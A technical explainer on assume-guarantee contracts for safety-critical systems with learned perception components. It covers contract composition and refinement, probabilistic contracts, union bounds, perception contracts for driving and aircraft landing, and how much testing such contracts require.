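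A contract can also be useless because no component could satisfy it or no environment could meet its assumption. *Stochastic Assume-Guarantee Contracts for Cyber-Physical System Design Under Probabilistic Requirements* (Li, Nuzzo and colleagues, 2017) calls a contract consistent if it avoids the first problem and compatible if it avoids the second. A program can check both properties before anyone builds the component.

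### Replacing one contract with another

One contract refines another if it assumes no more and guarantees no less. For contracts in canonical form, (A, G) refines (A′, G′) when

A ⊇ A′ and G ⊆ G′.

If a new version of the detector reports equally fast and needs only 80 metres of visibility, its contract refines the old one, so it can replace the old detector anywhere. The contract of a version that needs 120 metres does not refine the old one, because it assumes more. The contract of a version that works down to 80 metres but takes 0.4 seconds to report does not refine it either, because it guarantees less, even though some customers might prefer that version.

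Delahaye and Caillaud prove that components that each satisfy their own contract together satisfy the composed contract. They also prove that refining each component's contract refines the composed contract. A supplier can therefore update the detector without asking the planner's team to repeat its analysis, as long as the new contract refines the old one.

### Fog on paper

The running example needs two contracts, which are illustrative:

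| Component | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Detector | V: visibility exceeds 100 m | R: every pedestrian within 40 m is reported within 0.3 s |
| Planner | R | S: the car stops before reaching any pedestrian |

The planner's guarantee is plausible at 50 km/h. The car travels about 4 metres in 0.3 seconds and then needs the 23 metres calculated earlier to stop, so it uses about 27 of the 40 metres available.

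Composition gives the contract of the two components together. In canonical form, the rule is

G = G₁ ∩ G₂,

A = (A₁ ∩ A₂) ∪ ¬(G₁ ∩ G₂).

Under the composed contract, both components' guarantees must hold. A behaviour satisfies the joint assumption if it meets both components' assumptions or if their guarantees rule it out. Without the second condition, the composed contract would require the car's surroundings to provide R, which the detector is supposed to provide.

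With the two contracts filled in, the joint guarantee is "(R or not V) and (S or not R)". The joint assumption is

(V and R) or (V and not R) or (R and not S).

The first two terms together reduce to V, because they cover every behaviour with good visibility, whether or not the detector reports in time. In the third, the planner receives its reports and still fails to stop, which its own contract rules out. The whole car therefore assumes only V, that visibility exceeds 100 metres, and its surroundings do not have to provide R.

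The system's own contract assumes the conditions in the operational design domain (ODD) and guarantees S. The composed contract refines it only if visibility exceeds 100 metres everywhere in the ODD. If the ODD just lists "fog", under ISO's rule for general attributes it includes fog with 50 metres of visibility, so the check fails and exposes the mismatch before anyone has driven the car or run a simulation. The ODD described earlier, which admits fog with at least 100 metres of visibility, fails only at exactly 100 metres, and an engineer can fix that by changing a word.

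The team can narrow the ODD, improve the detector or add a fog mode. In fog mode, the detector might guarantee to report pedestrians within 20 metres when visibility is between 50 and 100 metres, and the planner might then limit the car to 30 km/h, from which it can stop in about 12 metres. Engineers combine the ordinary and fog contracts by conjunction, which requires each guarantee to hold whenever its own assumption does. Herd and colleagues similarly write a contract for each weather situation, with estimated probabilities as guarantees. A fog mode also adds the assumption that the planner knows the visibility.

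### Computing contracts with Pacti

Doing this algebra by hand is impractical for dozens of components. *Pacti* (Incer, Badithela and colleagues, 2023) describes an open-source tool that computes the composed contract and states it using only the system's own inputs and outputs. According to the paper, earlier tools could verify a design in layers but offered limited support for computing a system's contract.

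One example connects two buffers in series. The first accepts an input *i* of up to 2 and guarantees an output no larger than *i*. The second accepts at most 1 and guarantees an output no larger than what it receives. Pacti returns a contract for the pair that assumes *i* ≤ 1 and guarantees a final output of at most *i*. The second buffer's limit becomes a limit on the system's input, just as the detector's need for visibility became an assumption in the whole car's contract.

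Pacti simplifies its results to keep them readable, so a computed contract can have stronger assumptions or weaker guarantees than the exact formula would give. It also rejects some feedback loops. For example, if a detector uses a tracker's output to decide where to search, and each contract includes an assumption about the other component's output, Pacti reports that the contracts cannot be composed.

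Pacti's first version handled linear inequalities but could not express conditions over time. *Computing GR(1) Assume–Guarantee Contracts* (Narter, Zhao and Incer, 2026) extended it to conditions on how a system starts, what always holds and what keeps recurring. In the paper's emergency-braking example, which uses mostly illustrative figures, a supervisor sends speed commands to a vehicle that may deviate from them by 0.5 m/s. The vehicle must be at least 1 metre from an obstacle after the next one-second step, so its speed in that step, in metres per second, can be at most the distance in metres minus 1. Because the vehicle's contract allows it to exceed the command by 0.5 m/s, the supervisor must meet a stricter limit and command at most the distance minus 1.5.

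The same example shows that an assumption about recurring conditions can easily be too weak. The case study that Narter and colleagues adapted assumed that urgent traffic conditions and warning conditions would each keep clearing. But the two could alternate forever, in which case the car would never move. Narter and colleagues therefore assume that the road is repeatedly free of both at the same time.

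### Contracts that hold with a probability

No learned detector reports every pedestrian in time, even in good visibility, so a realistic contract has to allow some failures. Delahaye and Caillaud attach a probability to the contract as a whole. Their contracts specify which inputs vary at random and how those inputs are distributed. A component satisfies a contract at level β if the guarantee holds with probability at least β, whatever values the other inputs take.

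If two components satisfy their contracts at levels β₁ and β₂, the pair satisfies the composed contract at level β₁ × β₂. This rule applies only when the contracts have separate, independent random inputs. If the same fog is a random input in both a camera's contract and a lidar's contract, the theory does not define their composition, so engineers cannot multiply the levels by mistake.

Under the theory, two components also can't be composed if one component's output is modeled as a random input to the other. The planner's team in the running example modeled the detector's output this way when they simulated detections with independent 4% misses. Delahaye and Caillaud's workaround is to make the detector's reports an ordinary input again. The planner then has to handle any reports the detector sends, and its design can no longer assume that misses are independent.

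A component can satisfy a contract at a high level just because the contract's assumption seldom holds. Suppose a contract promises timely reports in fog, and 1% of drives are foggy. A detector that misses everyone in fog satisfies the contract at a level of 0.99, because the other 99% of drives count as successes. *ScenicProver* (2025), a framework for verifying systems with learned components, also counts a run as satisfying the contract when the assumption fails. Engineers can detect this problem by also calculating the success rate among only the runs in which the assumption holds.

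Li and colleagues put probabilities inside the assumptions and guarantees instead. A guarantee might be that, at every time step, the position error is below 1 metre with a probability of at least 0.95. A component either satisfies this or does not. But their notation applies each probability to a single time step, not to a sequence. If each of 12 frames is good with a probability of 0.95, the chance that all 12 are good is 95% if the frames are always all good or all bad, 54% if errors are independent, and 40% if no sequence contains more than one bad frame. All three cases satisfy the guarantee, but the planner's safety may depend on which one holds.

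Their algorithms also need a model of the system as linear equations with random noise, so a learned detector would have to be modeled as noise of a known kind. Hampus and Nyberg, in *A Theory of Probabilistic Contracts*, offer a more general theory that covers continuous time and continuous quantities. They list machine learning among the sources of probability in engineered systems, alongside hardware failures and sensors that report nonexistent objects. They also provide rules for proving that a set of component contracts is enough to meet a system contract, and illustrate the rules with emergency braking.

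A system contract of this kind might require the probability of reaching an unsafe state within 10,000 hours to be less than 0.05, an example Hampus and Nyberg give in *Verifying Refinement of Probabilistic Contracts Using Timed Automata (With Proofs)*. Even with a proof that the component contracts together imply this requirement, testing is still needed to show that a particular detector meets its own contract.

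### The union bound

When every contract has to hold, engineers can calculate a minimum probability of success without assuming independence. If two contracts hold with probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂, they fail with probabilities 1 − *p*₁ and 1 − *p*₂. The chance that at least one fails is no more than the sum of these, so both hold with a probability of at least

*p*₁ + *p*₂ − 1.

The probability that *m* contracts all hold is at least the sum of their probabilities minus (*m* − 1), or zero if that is negative. Ten contracts that each hold with probability 0.99 therefore all hold with probability at least 0.90.

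| Contracts | Probability of each | Minimum for all | If independent | Maximum for all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.980 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.904 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0 | 0.366 | 0.99 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.316 | 0.75 |

With ten reliable components, assuming independence raises the result only from 0.90 to 0.904, so there is little reason to risk that assumption. The bound becomes useless when the individual failure probabilities add up to 1 or more, and it is demanding for safety-critical systems. To guarantee 99.99% overall, each of ten equal contracts must hold with 99.999% probability, and showing that for one component with 95% confidence takes about 300,000 independent trials without a failure.

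Independence matters far more for redundant components, where only one has to work, as with the two detectors that missed the same person.

Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, provide data on this from pairs of language-model agents that hand work to each other. Their main experiment covered 18,000 tasks. When both agents ran the same model, both failed in 90% of the tasks in which either did. Agents with the same model each succeeded about 61% of the time. Together these figures imply:

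| | Union bound | Assuming independence | Implied by the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both agents succeed | at least 22% | 37% | about 59% |
| Both agents fail | at most 39% | 15% | about 37% |

Assuming that the two agents fail independently is too pessimistic if the task needs both, and dangerously optimistic if one is there to catch the other's failures. Using a different model for the second agent weakened the association between their failures, but choosing one from a different company made no significant further difference. The study is a preprint by independent researchers. It covers text-based tasks, so its percentages do not apply to pedestrian detectors.

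Bhardwaj and colleagues also show how to improve on the union bound without assuming independence. They measure how often groups of components succeed together, then search every probability distribution consistent with those measurements for the lowest chance that all succeed. For a four-stage system, data on single stages and pairs gave a minimum of 25%, and adding data on groups of three raised it to 41%. Like the union bound, the result applies only to the mix of tasks and the model versions used to collect the data, so a probability measured in clear weather cannot simply be combined with one measured at night.

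### A detector requirement from a crosswalk target

Pacti can also compute a contract for a missing part from a contract for the whole system and one for the other parts. This operation is called the quotient. Incer and colleagues use it to derive a detector's requirements from a safety target for a car approaching a crosswalk.

The crosswalk may contain a pedestrian, another object or nothing. At each time step, the car uses the controller that matches what the detector reports. The detector's true-positive rate for pedestrians, TP, is another name for its recall. To connect this rate to safety, the researchers built a Markov chain, a model that moves between states with fixed probabilities. They took those probabilities from the detector's confusion matrix, which records how often it mistakes each class for each of the others. They then calculated the probability *P* that the car meets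 its safety requirement for pedestrians, and found a straight line that stays below the results:

*P* ≥ 1.58 × TP − 0.622, provided TP is at least 0.6.

The system contract assumes a distance *d* to the crosswalk of between 1 and 10, in unspecified units, and sets the target

*P* ≥ 0.99 × (1 − 0.1*d*).

The controller is sure to meet the target if 1.58 × TP − 0.622 is at least 0.99 − 0.099*d*. Solving for TP gives Pacti's result:

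TP ≥ 1.02 − 0.063*d*, and TP ≥ 0.6.

| Distance | Target for *P* | Required true-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| 3 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 7 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.60 |

Beyond a distance of about 6.7, the 0.6 minimum applies. It comes from the controller's contract, because the researchers calculated the straight line only for the range of rates they sampled. For the other two classes, the minimums in the controllers' contracts already satisfy the system targets at every distance, so the detector needs a true-positive rate of at least 0.3 for other objects and 0.6 for an empty crosswalk.

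The target is too weak for a real car, since it allows failure in about one approach in nine at a distance of 1 and requires nothing at a distance of 10. But even with a perfect detector, the line guarantees a *P* of only 0.958. A target of 0.99 at every distance would require a true-positive rate of 1.02, which is impossible, so improving the detector would not be enough, and the engineers would have to redesign the controller or find a tighter bound.

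The derived contract also rests on an unstated assumption. A Markov chain built this way draws a new classification at each step, regardless of whether the last one was right. If the detector's errors persist, as in the running example, the detector could meet the contract that Pacti computed while the car missed its safety target. To prevent this, engineers would have to add a limit on persistent errors to the detector's guarantees.

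## Contracts written for learned perception

The contract that Pacti computed for the crosswalk limits how often a detector may be wrong, but not the sequence in which errors may occur. Researchers have since written contracts that restrict individual outputs or sequences of outputs. They derive some from images that a network has processed, and others from the system that uses the network's output. ScenicProver combines proofs, simulation tests and suppliers' guarantees.

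### A bound on every output

A perception contract is a bound on a perception module's output, given the true state, that is tight enough to keep the closed-loop system safe. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, define it with three functions. In state *x* and environmental conditions *e*, the perception module outputs *h*(*x*, *e*). The controller *g* turns an output into a command, and the dynamics *f* give the next state. *R* is a set of safe states that the system should never leave. The contract is a map M that gives each true state *x* a set M(*x*) of permitted outputs, and it needs two properties:

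- Conformance: for every *x* in *R* and every *e* in the conditions covered, *h*(*x*, *e*) is in M(*x*).
- Correctness: for every *x* in *R* and every output *y* in M(*x*), the next state *f*(*x*, *g*(*y*)) is in *R*.

If both conditions hold, a system that starts in *R* stays there. Engineers can prove correctness from the controller and the dynamics without analysing the network, and then test whether the network satisfies the contract.

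As an illustration, suppose a car is *x* metres to the right of the lane's centre and must stay within 1 metre of it. At each step, the controller moves the car back by half the offset *y* that the camera reports, so the next offset is *x* − *y*/2. The car stays in its lane if *y* is between 2*x* − 2 and 2*x* + 2, which gives this contract:

| True offset | Permitted estimates |
|---|---|
| 0 m (centre) | −2 m to 2 m |
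| 0.5 m | −1 m to 3 m |
| 1 m (right edge) | 0 m to 4 m |

When the car is at the centre of its lane, the camera's estimate of its position can be off by up to 2 metres in either direction without the car leaving the lane. At the right edge, the estimate can be up to 3 metres too far right but only 1 metre too far left. An estimate that is 1.2 metres too far left is therefore harmless at the centre but takes the car out of its lane at the right edge.

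The proof covers every sequence of permitted outputs, including the same error repeated indefinitely, so the planner's team would not have to assume that errors are independent. But it requires the output to stay within M at every step. After a single violation, the proof no longer applies, although the car may still be safe.

*Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems* (Astorga et al., 2023) presents algorithms that synthesise such contracts from a finite set of images. The paper applies them to vision-based lane tracking for an electric vehicle and to an agricultural robot that uses vision to follow crop rows. It reports that the contracts also worked well on images collected later, while the systems were monitored in operation.

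### Finding the conditions in which a landing system is safe

A network that works in daylight may fail in glare, and a contract wide enough to cover both could be too loose to keep the system safe. In *Refining Perception Contracts*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) therefore search for a contract and the conditions it covers at the same time. Their main case is a simulated aircraft that lands by camera, starting 2.3 kilometres from the touchdown point. A neural network finds key points on the runway in each image, and a geometric calculation uses them to estimate the aircraft's position and orientation. The aircraft must stay within a series of shrinking boxes along its approach or abandon the landing.

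The environment has two variables, the brightness of the ambient light and the angle of the sun. The algorithm works as follows:

1. It samples aircraft states and lighting conditions and runs the real perception code on the resulting images.
2. It fits a contract to the results. One regression predicts the typical estimate for each true state, and a second predicts a radius around it that contains a chosen share of the estimates.
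3. It replaces the perception code with the contract and computes every position the aircraft could reach.
4. If all these positions are inside the boxes, it returns the contract and the conditions. If at some moment they are all outside, it returns a counterexample.
5. If some are inside and some outside, it splits the set of starting positions in two, removes lighting conditions in which the estimates were poor, and repeats the process with a new contract.

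The number of samples depends on how precisely the team wants to know the conformance rate. To be within a margin ε with a confidence of 1 − δ, it needs

*n* = ln(1/δ) / (2ε²).

For a margin of 1 percentage point and 99.9% confidence, the formula gives about 34,500 samples, and the researchers used 40,000. Strictly, the formula applies only to a contract chosen before sampling, but the regressions fit the contract to the same samples.

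After 12 rounds, the algorithm found a contract to which 92.4% of the estimates conformed, and a set of lighting conditions in which the contract kept the aircraft inside the boxes. When the sun was 14 to 23 degrees off the runway's direction, landing was unreliable in near-normal ambient light because glare hid the key points, but reliable in much dimmer light because the sun made up for the missing brightness. An ODD with separate limits on brightness and sun angle could not exclude the glare without also excluding safe combinations.

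The researchers then simulated landings with the real perception code:

| Conditions | Landings | Stayed inside the boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the set the algorithm found | 30 | 30 |
| Outside that set | 10 | 2 |
| Counterexample found for a second set of starting positions | 30 | 0 |

The algorithm separated good conditions from bad ones well, but the proof alone does not explain the 30 successful landings. Of the roughly 30,000 estimates used in them, 410 fell outside the contract, an average of nearly 14 per landing. In one landing, the aircraft left the region that the analysis had calculated it could reach, though it stayed inside the boxes. Thirty successes in 30 attempts are consistent with a failure rate of up to about 10%.

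In a second case, a drone flying through a series of gates, perception was so sensitive to fog and darkness that Li, Yang and colleagues set a lower conformance target of 70%, and achieved 72.4%. All 20 simulated flights within the conditions they identified were safe, while 19 of the 20 outside those conditions were unsafe.

### Requiring the system to recover

A system can satisfy a perception contract and still perform poorly. In the lane example, a car at the right edge whose camera always reports an offset of zero stays in its lane but never returns to the centre. Li, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains*, replace the correctness condition with a stricter one. They use a Lyapunov function V(*x*), which measures how far the system is from where it should be. For every output the contract permits, V must fall at a set rate or faster until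 the system reaches a target region.

The target has to be a region because no camera is exact. If the camera in the lane example is accurate to within 0.3 metres, the controller always steers the right way when the car is more than 0.3 metres off centre. Closer in, the estimate can have the wrong sign, causing the controller to steer the car outwards. The contract can therefore guarantee only that the car settles to within 0.3 metres of the centre.

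The algorithm resembles the earlier one. It fits a contract, divides the state space into small cells and computes an upper bound on V's rate of change in each. If V might not decrease in some cell outside the target region, the algorithm removes some environmental conditions and fits a new contract. The researchers applied it to an aircraft that had to come within 3.6 metres of its planned approach path. They used rendered images and Google Earth images of Heathrow and O'Hare airports, with varying light and snow. For both sets of images, they report finding conditions in which the landing system is stable.

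### Correcting estimates while driving

M gives the permitted outputs for a known true state, but a car on the road knows only the output. Miao and colleagues therefore use the contract in reverse. For an output *y*, the preimage

M⁻¹(*y*) = {*x* : *y* is in M(*x*)}

is the set of true states that could have produced it. If the camera puts the car ahead at 20 metres, and in heavy rain that estimate could come from any true distance between 12 and 25 metres, their method acts as though the distance were 12.

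In practice, they learned the preimage directly from data. They drove a simulated car for three hours in 20 kinds of weather and recorded 5,000 pairs of true states and estimates. They used these pairs to train a Bayesian neural network, which has random weights and so gives a range of outputs for the same input. At each step, the correction samples possible states from this network, picks the riskiest one that is still in *R*, and passes it to the controller as if it were an exact measurement. If the real perception conforms to the contract, and any command that is safe in a riskier state is also safe in a less risky one, the car provably stays in *R*.

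The test was a cruise-control task in the CARLA simulator, in which the car had to keep its lane and avoid hitting the vehicle ahead. Three tracks, six kinds of weather and three steering methods made 54 scenarios. All 54 were safe with perfect perception. With real detectors (YOLOv8 for vehicles and LaneNet for lanes), the car was safe only in the nine clear-weather scenarios. The correction made 33 of the 45 unsafe scenarios safe and kept the other nine safe.

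| Steering method | Unsafe without correction | Made safe by correction |
|---|---|---|
| Modified Pure Pursuit | 15 | 6 |
| Modified Stanley | 15 | 12 |
| Kinematic | 15 | 15 |

The researchers attribute the 12 remaining failures to lapses in conformance, and on test data the true state was in the learned preimage only 91.2% of the time. Failures varied by steering method even though all three methods used the same learned preimage, so the harm a lapse did must have depended partly on the controller.

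In the 33 recovered scenarios, the car took 2.8% longer on average than it did with perfect perception, so it did not stay safe by driving very slowly. The paper appeared as a preprint in September 2026, but a copy was online by 2024, and newer detectors might leave fewer errors to correct.

### Computing the assumption without the network

If a contract is fitted to one network's outputs, a new network needs a new contract. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, avoid this by leaving the network out of the analysis. They compute the weakest assumption about its outputs that keeps the rest of the system safe. "Weakest" means that the assumption rules out nothing unnecessarily, so the system is safe exactly when the network satisfies it.

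One example is an aircraft that steers along a taxiway using a camera. A network called TaxiNet estimates the plane's distance from the centre line and its heading angle. The plane must stay within 8 metres of the line and point within 35 degrees of the line's direction. The simplest version of the model has three positions (left of centre, central or right of centre) and three headings (left, straight or right), so there are nine possible estimates. For each estimate, the controller goes straight, turns left or turns right.

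The procedure is as follows:

1. Check that the controller and the plane are safe if perception is perfect, so that any remaining problem comes from perception.
2. Let the estimates take any value at all, and find every sequence that leads to an unsafe state.
3. Work backwards from the unsafe states. If the plane's next movement would make it unsafe whatever the network reports, the estimate before that movement is already an error.
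4. Remove all the sequences that do not guarantee safety. Those that remain are the weakest assumption.

Suppose the plane starts on the centre line, pointing straight. Three of the nine estimates make the controller go straight: the correct one, "left of centre, pointing right" and "right of centre, pointing left". The network could report either of the wrong ones forever without causing harm. If it reports "central, pointing left", the controller turns right, and the plane ends up right of centre and pointing right. Only a left turn is safe from there, so the next estimate has to be one of the three that produce one.

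The same analysis yields requirements for single images. When the plane is between 2.7 and 8 metres right of centre and points more than 11.66 degrees to the right, the network must give one of those three estimates, of which one is correct and two are wrong but harmless. These requirements are stricter than the full assumption, but a team can check them on shuffled test images. The researchers' industry partner was using them to help write requirements for the network.

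The assumption also stayed manageable as they made the model finer:

| Possible estimates | States in the model of controller and plane | States in the assumption | Time to compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 99 | 7 | 0.08 seconds |
| 93 | 8,919 | 91 | 0.4 seconds |
| 303 | 92,709 | 301 | 82 seconds |

Nobody can prove that a network this complex satisfies the assumption for every image, so Păsăreanu and colleagues propose monitoring the network in operation. The monitor follows the sequence of estimates and stops the system at the first one that breaks the assumption. It can do this without the plane's true position because the model specifies where the plane starts and how far each command moves it. The guarantee therefore depends on the real plane moving as the model does.

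A model checker confirmed that the monitored system never reached an unsafe state. But for both versions of the network studied, the chance that the monitor would eventually stop the plane approached 100% as taxiing time grew, more slowly for the more accurate version. An accurate network is still needed to keep the plane from stopping too often to be useful.

### Combining proofs, tests and suppliers' guarantees

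Engineers often know more about some parts of a system than others. *ScenicProver* lets them support each component's contract with the best evidence available, whether a formal proof, simulation tests or an assumption such as a supplier's guarantee. It then calculates a lower bound on the probability that the whole system meets its contract, and lists the evidence for that bound.

The framework's main example is an emergency braking system that must stay more than 5 metres from the car ahead. It uses the median of the distance readings from a radar, a laser and a camera. The radar's supplier guarantees accuracy to within 10 centimetres if the car ahead is at least 1.8 metres wide. The laser's supplier guarantees the same accuracy if there is no rain or snow. The camera has no guarantee.

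If two of three readings are within 10 centimetres of the truth, the median of all three is too, however wrong the third is. For example, if the true distance is 20 metres and the readings are 19.9, 20.1 and 35, the median is 20.1. The developers could therefore prove that perception was accurate in dry weather behind a wide car, which covers 35% of the test conditions, and spend all their simulation time on the other 65%.

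The rest of the argument has three parts. A proof shows that the controller brakes fully whenever the estimated distance is too short. The developers assume that the speedometer is accurate, and that full braking slows the car as expected with a probability of at least 99%. The union bound then combines the figures. Perception met its contract with a probability of at least 95.59%, so the whole system meets its own with at least

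0.9559 + 0.99 − 1 = 0.9459.

The developers compared this with a baseline that did not use the suppliers' guarantees. Each analysis had eight hours of simulation and 99.8% confidence.

| | Without suppliers' guarantees | With suppliers' guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Simulations run | 4,153 | 4,177 |
| Usable samples that met the perception contract | 93.9% | 96.4% |
| Lower bound for perception | 92.55% | 95.59% |
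| Lower bound for the whole system | 91.55% | 94.59% |

The published assurance case shows that the baseline tests covered only the perception contract, although the paper describes the baseline as testing the system as a whole. The proof about the controller and the assumption about the brakes are the same in both columns. The bounds are also not collision rates, because a run counts as a failure if perception was off by 11 centimetres, even if the car stopped in time.

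The source of the three-point gain is unclear. Proving part of the space adds samples without more simulation, but the narrower statistical margin that results accounts for only about half a point. The rest comes from a higher success rate, although the two analyses should have had about the same rate if they covered the same mix of conditions. The difference is too large to be chance. One possible explanation is that the simulated radar or laser sometimes broke its guarantee. The baseline would have counted those runs as failures, while the proof assumes that the guarantees hold.

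The second example is a cleaner comparison because its baseline tests the whole system. A simulated drone flies along a wall in wind, using satellite positioning and a camera-based position estimate. Proofs and suppliers' guarantees cover 53% of the conditions. Neither analysis found a failure in eight hours of simulation. Whole-system testing gave a lower bound of 99.61% and the combined method gave 99.81%, both at 99.9% confidence.

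The proof lowered the highest failure rate consistent with the evidence from about 1 in 250 to 1 in 540. When no test fails, this limit shrinks roughly in proportion to the share of conditions that still need testing, so proving half of the conditions cuts the number of tests needed by about half. At the same simulation speed, showing a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 would take about 150 hours with the proof and 315 without it.

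*ScenicProver* counts each simulated run as one trial, so its bounds do not require errors within a run to be independent. But neither of its two examples uses a real neural network. The braking system's "camera" returns the true distance plus a little random noise, and the drone's sensors return the true position plus errors of a chosen size. The examples demonstrate how the method combines evidence, but not how good the bound would be for a real detector.

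Writing the proofs may be becoming less of an obstacle. The developers spent significant time writing the braking proofs by hand, whereas Claude Code, an AI programming tool, wrote the drone proofs in a few minutes. The framework generates the statements to be proved, and a separate program, Lean, checks each proof and would reject a faulty one from the AI.

### Modelling how often a network errs

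The proofs for all the perception contracts above require full conformance, but real modules achieved only 72% to 92%. A probabilistic model avoids this gap by describing how often each output occurs instead of setting limits on every output. Such a model is conservative if it overstates the risk when the data are uncertain. Salay and colleagues did this by using the upper end of a confidence interval for their detector's miss rate.

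Păsăreanu and colleagues built a model of this kind to estimate how often their monitor would stop the plane. They ran TaxiNet on 11,108 images and recorded how often it gave each estimate in each true state. These are the figures for the plane's heading:

| True heading | Reported left | Reported straight | Reported right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 95.7% | 4.3% | 0% |
| Straight | 30.4% | 67.5% | 2.1% |
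| Right | 10.7% | 37.7% | 51.6% |

A perception contract wide enough to cover every output in this table would be useless, because it would let the network report "left" when the plane pointed right, which can steer it off the taxiway. The probabilistic model can still produce an answer. Starting on the centre line and pointing straight, the plane has about an 8% chance of being stopped by the monitor at the second estimate. (The model is coarse, since one turn moves the plane a third of the way across the taxiway.)

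Like the Markov chain for the crosswalk, this model draws a new error at every step. If the network instead repeated its first heading estimate at the second step, perhaps because the same shadow was still in view, the chance would be about 33%. The weakest assumption would be the same in both cases, and the monitor would stop the plane before either kind of error made the plane unsafe.

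## How far contracts make mismatches analyzable

Contracts make an assumption mismatch analyzable if engineers can write down the property the consumer relies on, compare it with the component's guarantees before deployment, and notice when it stops holding in use. How much of this they can do depends on the property.

| Property | Written as an assumption | Checked before deployment | Monitored in use |
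|---|---|---|---|
| Format | Yes, as a schema | Yes, largely by construction | Yes, on every output |
| Coverage | Yes, as limits on conditions | Logic can compare the limits; performance within them needs tests | Only for listed conditions that sensors can measure |
| Error distribution | Yes, as limits on error size or runs of misses | On labelled sequences | Only with a second source of truth |
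| Calibration | Yes, as a limit on the gap between score and frequency | On labelled data from the same conditions | Only over many cases with known outcomes |
| Meaning | Partly, as definitions and cross-checks | By review and cases with known answers | Only against another record |

Format is the easiest property to check because a validator needs only the output. The other properties depend on the world outside the component, so checking them takes labelled data, another sensor or a later outcome.

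Calibration does not fit the basic theory of contracts, in which each behaviour is checked on its own. One false detection with a score of 0.8 does not show that a detector is miscalibrated, so engineers need a probabilistic contract and many labelled cases. A hospital can get these labels later by looking up whether patients developed sepsis, but engineers may never find out whether someone was standing at a spot a car passed.

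Independence of errors, which no single drive can refute, raises the same problem, but consumers can often rely on a simpler assumption. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin, 2025) cites a control method by Yang and Ozay whose safety proof assumes that at most *k* of any *m* consecutive measurements are missing. The planner in the running example needs this property with *m* = 5 and *k* = 4. Five misses in a row on labelled video would refute it.

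Assumptions about what a value means are the hardest to write down. A tool that composes contracts treats "distance" only as a symbol, so two contracts can match even when a detector measures the distance to a car's centre and the planner expects the distance to its rear bumper. The planner's figure is then about 2 metres too large. Written definitions help, but somebody has to read and compare them.

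### An assumption that nobody wrote down

Suppose a planner brakes when a detector's score for a spot in the road exceeds 0.01. The two contracts, with illustrative figures, are:

| Component | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Detector | Visibility exceeds 100 m | Every spot within 40 m gets a score within 0.3 s |
| Planner | Every spot within 40 m gets a score within 0.3 s | The car brakes wherever the chance of a person exceeds 1% |

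The detector guarantees exactly what the planner assumes, so their contracts compose. The combined contract guarantees that, in good visibility, the car brakes wherever the chance of a person exceeds 1%. On the road, the detector gives some spots a score of 0.005, but people are standing at 5% of them. The car does not brake for these spots, even though the chance of a person there is above 1%.

The composition theorem is still correct, because it applies only if each component satisfies its own contract. The planner violates its contract, since it can receive every score on time and still fail to brake. Testing the planner with miscalibrated scores could reveal this, but a team that takes calibration for granted has no reason to run such a test.

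If the planner's team adds "scores are calibrated" to its assumptions, the refinement check then fails, as it did for fog, because the detector does not guarantee calibration. The detector's team can then guarantee a limit on miscalibration near 0.01, or the planner's team can allow for the error. Contract checking can find a missing guarantee only if someone has stated the corresponding assumption.

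Engineers can look for unstated assumptions by testing the consumer with any input its contract permits. Păsăreanu and colleagues did this for their taxiing aircraft by letting the network's estimates take any value. Testing the planner this way would include the case where a spot gets a score of 0.005 while somebody is standing there. The test works only if the model of the planner and its surroundings includes both the score and the person.

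### What published guarantees assume

Li and colleagues examined how researchers state assumptions in 104 papers on control, verification and runtime assurance, published between 2014 and 2024. The papers concern cyber-physical systems, in which software controls physical equipment. Li and colleagues extracted 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees, and labelled each assumption with one or more of 14 tags.

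| Subject of assumption | Share of the 637 tags |
|---|---|
| Models, including neural networks | 53.8% |
| External constraints, such as other road users | 19.0% |
| Physical properties, starting states and timing | 18.7% |
| Sensing and perception | 8.5% |

Safety was the most common kind of guarantee, but assumptions about perception made up a smaller share of the assumptions behind safety guarantees than of those behind feasibility or performance guarantees. Papers rarely stated assumptions about neural networks, and those they did state were typically properties set in training, such as a limit on how sharply the output can change with the input.

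The 8.5% does not measure how many assumptions were missing, because a proof may need ten assumptions about its model and only one about its camera. Li and colleagues also warn that their broad tag for system abstractions may include some assumptions about sensing, perception and networks, and that their sample probably under-represents perception research. Page limits may also explain some omissions. The survey is therefore better evidence of how researchers write up guarantees than of what engineers leave out of real systems.

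Li and colleagues recommend that papers state limits on sensor noise, dropouts and delay, the minimum recall for safety-critical classes, and a network's calibration error. They also want authors to show how the guarantee changes as these limits loosen. This would expose the planner's reliance on calibrated scores, but stating a minimum recall would not have prevented the original collision.

### How many tests a contract needs

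A common objection is that tests can show conformance only on sampled data. A contract can allow for this by stating a failure rate and a confidence level. Li and colleagues suggest the form

Pr_D [ Pr_Ω [guarantee holds] ≥ 1 − α ] ≥ 1 − δ.

The inner probability is over what happens in operation, and the outer one is over which data the team happened to collect. With α = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the team has 95% confidence that the guarantee holds in at least 99% of runs.

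A component with failure rate *p* has a (1 − *p*)ⁿ chance of passing *n* independent trials without a failure. Setting that chance to 0.05 gives *n* ≈ 3/*p*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The last column below assumes one relevant encounter per minute of driving.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials without a failure | Driving time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 5 hours |
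| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 500 hours |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 5.7 years |

One failure raises the requirement to about 4.7/*p* trials, and two raise it to 6.3/*p*. A component that only just meets its contract will probably not pass. If its true failure rate is half the limit, it has a 22% chance of completing 3/*p* trials without a failure, and the chance rises to 74% at a tenth of the limit.

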